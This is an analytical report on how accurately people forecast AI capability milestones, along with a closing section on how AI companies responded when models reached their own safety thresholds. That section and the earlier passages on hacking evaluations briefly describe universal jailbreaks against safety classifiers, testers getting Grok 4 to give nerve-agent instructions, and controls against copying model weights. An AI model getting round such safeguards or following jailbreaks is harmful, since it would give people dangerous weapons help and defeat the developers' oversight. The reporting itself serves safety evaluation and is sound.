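Forecasts about dangerous capabilities matter more for thresholds than forecasts about contests. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

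*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected an AI model to match the top team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the forecast was more than five years too late.

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. The respondents had in effect named a warning threshold, without knowing that models were about to reach it. If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

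Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a similar mistake among people who generally expected rapid progress. It analyzed a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

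The forecasters did worse on hacking and biology. They expected the best model to score 62 percent on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, but it scored 82 percent. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

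The UK's AI Security Institute tracks a time horizon for hacking, which works like METR's but uses cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, based on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "significantly outperformed" even the faster trend.

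A developer that uses a doubling time to set a threshold is treating it as a forecast. If the developer planned for 12 months of warning based on 8-month doublings, it would get only about 7 months if capabilities doubled every 4.7 months instead.

The institute couldn't say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both succeeded almost every time on the institute's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure them well. Claude Mythos Preview also completed two simulated attacks. It completed a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The institute cautioned that its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against companies that are defending themselves.

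### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey since June 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has more than 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which suggests they answered carefully.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, which was more than four years early.

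This case is less impressive than it sounds because the section had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's success rate is about 15 to 58 percent. Even the bottom of that interval is higher than the median expert expected for 2026.

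In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of the year were left. (Naam gives 4 hours for the same model.) By the institute's figure, the model had passed the public's forecast and was slightly short of the experts', which already looked likely to be too low.

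A harder case is the panel's forecast on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. They disagreed widely, and a quarter gave at least even odds by 2030. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who claimed in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them.

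Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring that AI work independently and that a journal publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (October 2026) describes results related to two more prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture. Neither problem was solved. One result narrows the region where a counterexample to the Riemann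 hypothesis could lie, and the other covers a special class of cases of the Hodge conjecture.

A Lean proof rules out gaps in the logic, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the computer checked the statement required for the prize. The Clay Institute then requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't recognize a proof published in autumn 2026 before autumn 2028. Until mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes result, it is a company's claim and doesn't count as a milestone that arrived early.

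The same rule makes the panel's 10 percent for 2027 look too high, whatever AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40 percent for 2030. If the proof holds up, the panel's 20 percent for 2030 will have been low, but that alone wouldn't show it was a bad forecast, since events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five.

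AI may have caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1 to 2 years. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up on the institute's own benchmark of real-world questions.

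That would make Cowen right, at least on this benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters, disputes how the institute reported an earlier survey on the subject in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It objects to a summary that called superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating the benchmark, and argues that the full report was much more nuanced.

### The main forecasts and outcomes

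Some forecasts gave a date, while others gave a probability or a score, so it isn't always possible to say how many years early a milestone came.

| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Outcome | How early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a top Go player | Rémi Coulom, 2014 | About 2024 | March 2016 | About 8 years |
| Writing a good high-school essay | 352 researchers, 2016 | Even chance by 2026 | Plausibly March 2023 | About 3 years |
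| About 50% on MATH | 60–70 Hypermind forecasters, August 2021 | June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years |
| Olympiad gold medal | 169 experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | July 2025 | No single date forecast |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | Christiano and Yudkowsky, February 2022 | Under 8% and over 16% | July 2025 | No single date forecast |
| Cybench score at the end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents, around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points higher |
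| Matching top virologists on a test | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, around the start of 2025 | After 2030 | By April 2025 | More than 5 years |
| Matching top human forecasters | Nate Silver, 2025 | 10–15 years | Probably 2026, on one benchmark | About 9 years or more |
| Help with a Millennium Prize problem | 277 experts, August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030 | Unverified claim, September 2026 | Too soon to say |
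| Doubling time for hacking tasks | UK AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 8 months | 4.7 months, then faster | A trend, with no date |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Panel of over 330 experts, November–December 2025 | End of 2030 | Soon after the survey | More than 4 years |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | Same panel, April–May 2026 | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8 | Not yet reached on May 8 |

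### Why were the forecasts too late?

One explanation is that people underestimate steady exponential growth. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. But this isn't strong evidence about AI, because they also failed to beat one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favored simple algorithms.

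Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low hadn't extended the existing trend, and in their written explanations argued only that the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they misjudged the companies' incentives rather than AI.

The panel's time-horizon forecast shows a different problem, which is that people can extrapolate correctly and still predict a milestone too late if they extend the wrong part of the curve. The forecast had the time horizon growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, or doubling about every seven months. This was METR's long-run trend, but by then most recent estimates of the doubling time were closer to four months, which would give about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert may have extended the older trend or expected a slowdown.

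Extrapolation also fails when a new method causes a jump. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. At that rate, reaching 75 percent would have taken more than half a century. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent in December 2024. This case supports the paper's claim that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", but the claim is too strong, since some forecasts for 2023 and 2025 were very accurate.

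Scores on the MATH benchmark also rose faster than forecast. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that a MATH score would exceed 55 percent by 2024. Google's Minerva then raised the record from about 7 percent to 50 percent in a single step. Google had trained it on a large amount of extra mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning.

More spending also helps, because it pays for larger models and more training. Steinhardt roughly estimated what caused the next 18-point gain on MATH. He attributed about 11 points to GPT-4's larger size, additional training data, and better balance between the two. He attributed another 8 to training the model on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, and subtracted about 1 because it had less specialized mathematical training. He thought the gain on MMLU came mainly from scale.

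The effects of spending and better methods are hard to separate. When AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015, it ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, far more than earlier Go programs had used. But a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs, so the extra hardware can't explain most of the improvement.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The survey's 421 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct starting figure, the two- to threefold growth that many of them expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Companies that earn more can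 afford to spend more on training, though revenue is not a direct measure of that spending.

Forecasters might do better by listing possible improvements separately and estimating how many points each might add, as Steinhardt did in his second-year forecast. He thought a total gain of about 14 points was easy to imagine. He expected only some of the improvements to happen, but most did. A forecaster who considers each improvement alone may find it unlikely and forget that several can arrive together. Steinhardt's forecast was fairly good, but he forgot an important cause of improvement, which is that larger models usually have more training data.

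The remaining explanation is that the tests were easier than the skills they were meant to measure. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond AI. Models may pass such a test sooner than people expect because they can do it without the understanding it seems to require, as may have happened with the Winograd schemas. Karnofsky accepts that programs may have reached human scores through intense specialization or flaws in the benchmarks. He doubts this explains everything, because practical uses of AI have grown at the same time.

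Language models had matched the top virologists on a written test before Active Site, a research organization, began a randomized trial in 2025 to see whether they helped novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes how 77 superforecasters and experts predicted the result. Novices with access to the models didn't clearly do better. Active Site found that 5.2 percent of them completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was well within chance, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Newer models might also help more.

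If models reach a warning threshold early because developers spent more or found a better training method, they will probably reach the danger threshold early too, leaving the developer less time than it planned for. If they reach it early because the test was easy, the danger may be as far off as before. A developer can't tell which has happened from the date alone, which is another reason to have a limit eval ready.

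## Which milestones came late, and is the record biased?

AI milestones have also come much later than predicted, sometimes by decades. In a November 1957 speech (published in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about 30 years after their date. The best candidate for the theorem came in 1996, when William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a person can do.

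Some skeptics made better predictions. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

Self-driving cars have also missed their predicted dates. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. In 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the technology. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee riding in each.

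In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. But Deena Mousa's essay "AI isn't replacing radiologists" (2025) reports that American training programs offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

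Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and newer predictions were similar to ones that had already failed. If forecasters always put human-level AI about 20 years away, their forecasts contain little information. But many of the 95 hadn't come due, and a 2010 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 may still be right.

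### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the 2021 forecast's accuracy, but notes that it predicted AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, about three years too late, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never happened.

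*AI 2027* described one detailed possibility and was not a firm prediction. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. The team accepted that including so much detail made the whole story less likely to come true.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The combined score in February 2026 was about 0.65, meaning that progress went about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

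OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, but the scenario had predicted two. The scenario's least accurate benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The best model's score rose from 72 percent to only 74.5 percent by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85 percent.

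The overall score depends heavily on the averaging method. The project averaged within each category first, which gives a lower score than averaging the individual predictions (0.75) or taking their median (0.84). Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly kept pace, so it counts for much more in those two figures. The project's preference for the lower score is sensible, because its main question was what AI could do with a given amount of computing power.

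A mistake in the project's published graph mattered even more. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. The same measurements therefore count as on time or late depending on whether they are compared with the model or the graph.

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, scored particularly badly, mainly because forecasters later lowered their estimate of its starting value. Suppose they believe uplift is 1.3 and expect it to reach 1.6, but later learn that it was really 1.0 and has risen to 1.3. Uplift has risen by as much as they expected, but it shows no progress when measured from their original estimate. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter, that a score of 17 percent for uplift came mostly from a revision of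 this kind.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace, after removing older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Removing them is reasonable for judging the current speed of progress, but it also took one of the worst misses out of the record. The update names public attention to AI as the biggest remaining error. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure attention, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the survey shows no change.

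The press had by then reported that the scenario was running late. Observer (2026) reported in April that the forecasters who wrote the scenario now expected artificial general intelligence between 2029 and 2032. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's new estimate of research speed at Anthropic to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That is one uncertain measure at one company, and it doesn't change the late results for 2025. The scenario's most important events are set in 2027 and aren't due yet.

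### The developer trial

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took about 20 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer.

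That August, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. It considered the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR also noted that some participants had several AI agents working at once, which made the time they spent on each task harder to interpret.

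METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but has only very weak evidence of how much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if each new line was worth as much as an old one, coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. That is a big assumption, because AI can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

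The developers' forecast was wrong in early 2025. The speedup they expected may have arrived within about a year, but nobody can date it precisely because the trial designed to measure it had lost the developers whose participation mattered most.

### The biology trial

AI matched top virologists years early on written tests, but those tests didn't measure whether a novice could do the work. Active Site measured this in a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet.

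Too few people finished the main sequence for a useful comparison, but the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, though chance could explain that difference too. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

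The result counts against the idea that a high score on a virology test means a novice can already do the work, but it doesn't show that AI gives no help.

### Naam's evidence from inside the companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 version of his critique, Naam quantifies the gap between benchmarks and the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. OpenAI had published monthly success rates for its models on tasks of different lengths, and Google had published a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

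Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours. The original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicts.

Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who have the general skills for a task but may not know the particular project. An expert who does know it can be up to ten times faster. Even the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times unexplained.

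The slow growth is harder to dismiss, although the staff's choice of tasks could explain some of it. People give AI more difficult work as it improves. A 15-minute request in October may be harder than one in June, so the success rate could stay flat while the models got better. The companies' data can't rule this out, because nobody gave every model the same tasks.

The best evidence against Naam's broader conclusion is METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues rely on this estimate, but Naam objects that METR had to leave its most compelling evidence out of the public report, and he cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. Naam is probably right about the length of task AI can do reliably, but that doesn't show that AI contributes little to research, because AI could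 speed research up by doing thousands of short tasks without completing any long ones alone.

If benchmark and real horizons both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put AI's arrival at a given task length about 20 months earlier on the benchmark than in real work. If real horizons grow more slowly, as Naam finds, this delay will keep growing.

### The main late milestones

| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Outcome | How late |
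|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | About 30 years |
| Important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Arguably 1996 | About 29 years |
| Any work a person can do | Simon, 1965 | 1985 | Not reached by late 2026 | More than 40 years |
| Ride-hailing car without a steering wheel | Ford, 2016 | 2021 | Ford stopped funding the project in 2022 | Abandoned |
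| Doing better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Not reached for the whole job | At least 5 years after the first date |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | Musk, 2019 | 2020 | A small service in 2025 | More than 5 years |
| Speeding up experienced programmers | 16 developers, early 2025 | 24% less time | About 20% more time | Probably about a year |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points lower |
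| OpenAI valuation of $500 billion | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months |

### Why can't we just count?

These cases and the early ones are not random samples, so comparing them can't show how often AI milestones come late. People remember AlphaGo's victory because it surprised them, and Hinton's remark because hospitals still employ radiologists. They more easily forget forecasts that were roughly right, such as some of those for 2023.

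Forecasts that aren't due yet cause a less obvious problem. A milestone forecast for 2035 can come early in 2026, but it can't come late until 2035 has passed. Suppose people made ten forecasts in 2020, and someone checks them at the end of 2026:

| Forecast date | Came early | Late or overdue | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After 2026 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All ten | 4 | 4 | 2 |

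Leaving out the two milestones that haven't been reached and aren't due yet gives four early out of eight, or 50 percent. But that count still includes the two early milestones from the second row, whose forecast dates haven't passed, and no milestone with a date still ahead can be counted as late. Of the six milestones whose forecast dates have passed, only two came early, or 33 percent. The final share for all ten will be between 40 and 60 percent.

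Real tallies have this bias. The forecasts about the virology test, LiveCodeBench Pro and matching human forecasters all pointed to 2030 or later, so in 2026 these milestones could only be recorded as early. Scoring a year's predictions before the year ends creates the same problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions with five months of the year left. A prediction that AI won't do something that year may already be wrong by then, but it can't be confirmed until the year ends.

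Extreme forecasts of fast progress can also go years before anyone can count them as late. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, ridicules a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, comparing it to assuming that a baby who doubled in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. He may well be right, but nobody can score the projection for another four years. Some shorter-term forecasts have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it judges mostly false, and Aidan McLau's 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

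### What naming a benchmark does to it

Once a test becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's task descriptions were public and many of the tasks lasting roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could hire a contractor to produce similar tasks and train on them. OpenAI has openly targeted such skills in training its coding models. The resulting gain can be real, but it would be larger on the test than on work that nobody had trained for. Models would then reach a given score earlier than a forecast of general progress had implied.

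Leaked test questions can raise scores too. To check for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they report that some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, but the leading models did barely any worse. Leaks can therefore distort a comparison, but they don't explain most of the progress on that test.

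Faulty questions can have the opposite effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found 42 percent of GSM8K's questions invalid. The Decoder's "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on" reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, so a model that solved every problem properly might score only about 84 percent. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 85 percent for mid-2025 was too high, but faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall.

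### One word can change the result

Hinton's forecast is nearly right if it is only about recognizing disease in some kinds of scan, but badly wrong if it is about replacing radiologists. Musk's "robotaxis" could mean cars that already carry passengers or cars that might do so after a software update.

The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have "AGI" by the end of 2025, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. He was wrong about the date. An AI could also meet his definition long before it met other definitions of AGI, so two people using different definitions could record the milestone years apart.

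*Hurtling through 2026* gives a more ordinary example. Its author predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, then decided after a run of AI proofs that he had been wrong. When he checked, the answer was less clear than he had assumed. A forecast like that has to specify whether a human may write up the AI's proof, which journals count, and whether the paper must be published or only accepted.

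### What a fair audit would need

An auditor would have to choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They could take every dated AI question from a few surveys and forecasting sites, and have someone other than the forecaster judge the results against the original wording. If the wording is ambiguous, the auditor should report the result under each reasonable reading.

The main count would include only forecasts whose dates have passed, whether or not AI reached the milestone. An auditor who also wanted to use forecasts with later dates could apply survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. This method can include milestones that haven't been reached yet without assuming when they will be.

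The auditor would also need to know what each forecaster meant by a date. If the dates are medians and the forecasts are good, about half the milestones should come early. Several forecasts about similar benchmarks should count for less than the same number about unrelated things.

Nobody has yet done an audit large enough to give a trustworthy figure for how often AI milestones come early. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes closest, because it fixed its questions in advance, but most of those questions had no answer by 2025, and few of the answered ones were about AI.

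### Tests early, effects late?

The evidence so far suggests that AI tends to pass tests earlier than people expect and to have practical effects later. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an early example. By 2018, language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

Test designers choose tasks that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them, the model never has to work with or against other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, add that people need time to fit AI into their work.

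There are exceptions on both sides. SWE-bench Verified scores came late, while AI companies' revenue, a practical effect, came early. Forecasters who agree about a benchmark can also disagree about what it means. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the startup Mechanize, which expects slower progress partly because it thinks benchmarks reveal less about the real world.

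How late an effect comes seems to depend on who has to change what they do. A hospital needs approval, insurance and retrained staff before it can use AI, and a novice in a laboratory needs hands-on skill. But an AI developer can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, and a criminal hacker doesn't need approval. Low adoption in the wider economy would therefore be a poor reason to worry less about automated AI research or cybercrime.

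A test score is therefore useful for a warning threshold because models tend to reach it before they can do the real work, although it will produce false alarms where that work is physical or messy. A randomized trial measures something closer to the real task but takes months. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer that waits for a worrying test score before designing such a trial will lose even more warning time.

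## What happened when AI companies' own thresholds were reached?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported models at or near the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. In most cases the company's tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though the company had no proof that it was. The companies usually responded by strengthening safeguards or restricting access. They also rewrote some of the frameworks, and critics accuse them of weakening their promises just as those promises were starting to apply.

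### Anthropic's biology threshold, May 2025

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, links capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 the company released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 applies once a model reaches the "CBRN-3" threshold, meaning it can "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

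Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, to be sufficiently far below the threshold, but noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for making biological weapons. Because it expected later models to come near the threshold soon, the company decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next leading model whatever the tests showed.

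Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, including on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them and kept studying whether they were necessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved only modestly and didn't come near the threshold.

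The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and replies in real time and block help with weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's protections reliably across many questions, and expected to strengthen its defences within days to weeks of finding one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that the company could notice and block an attempt to copy them out.

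These safeguards were mostly ready. Anthropic had already tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found fixes for the few promising jailbreaks testers discovered. But the classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, and the company called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. This is still the clearest case of a developer noticing an early sign and using the time before its next model to prepare.

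### OpenAI's biology threshold, July 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger thresholds for each type of risk, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

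In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that threshold if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and described its decision as precautionary.

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent got four of ten questions right on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. It also avoided an error common among earlier models in a test on acquiring pathogens, but did about as well as o3 on several other tests. Experts thought it could greatly help users, particularly those who already had laboratory experience. The strongest evidence was therefore about experienced users, which is worrying, but the threshold concerned novices.

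OpenAI began sending every biology prompt through extra checks. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on the system, and OpenAI patched them all.

Other companies didn't have to take the same precautions. A week earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information, and testers then got it to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities.

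### OpenAI's hacking thresholds, 2026

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep hackers from working at a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* describes an accompanying pilot that gave trusted users access for security work.

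The Critical threshold is much higher. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

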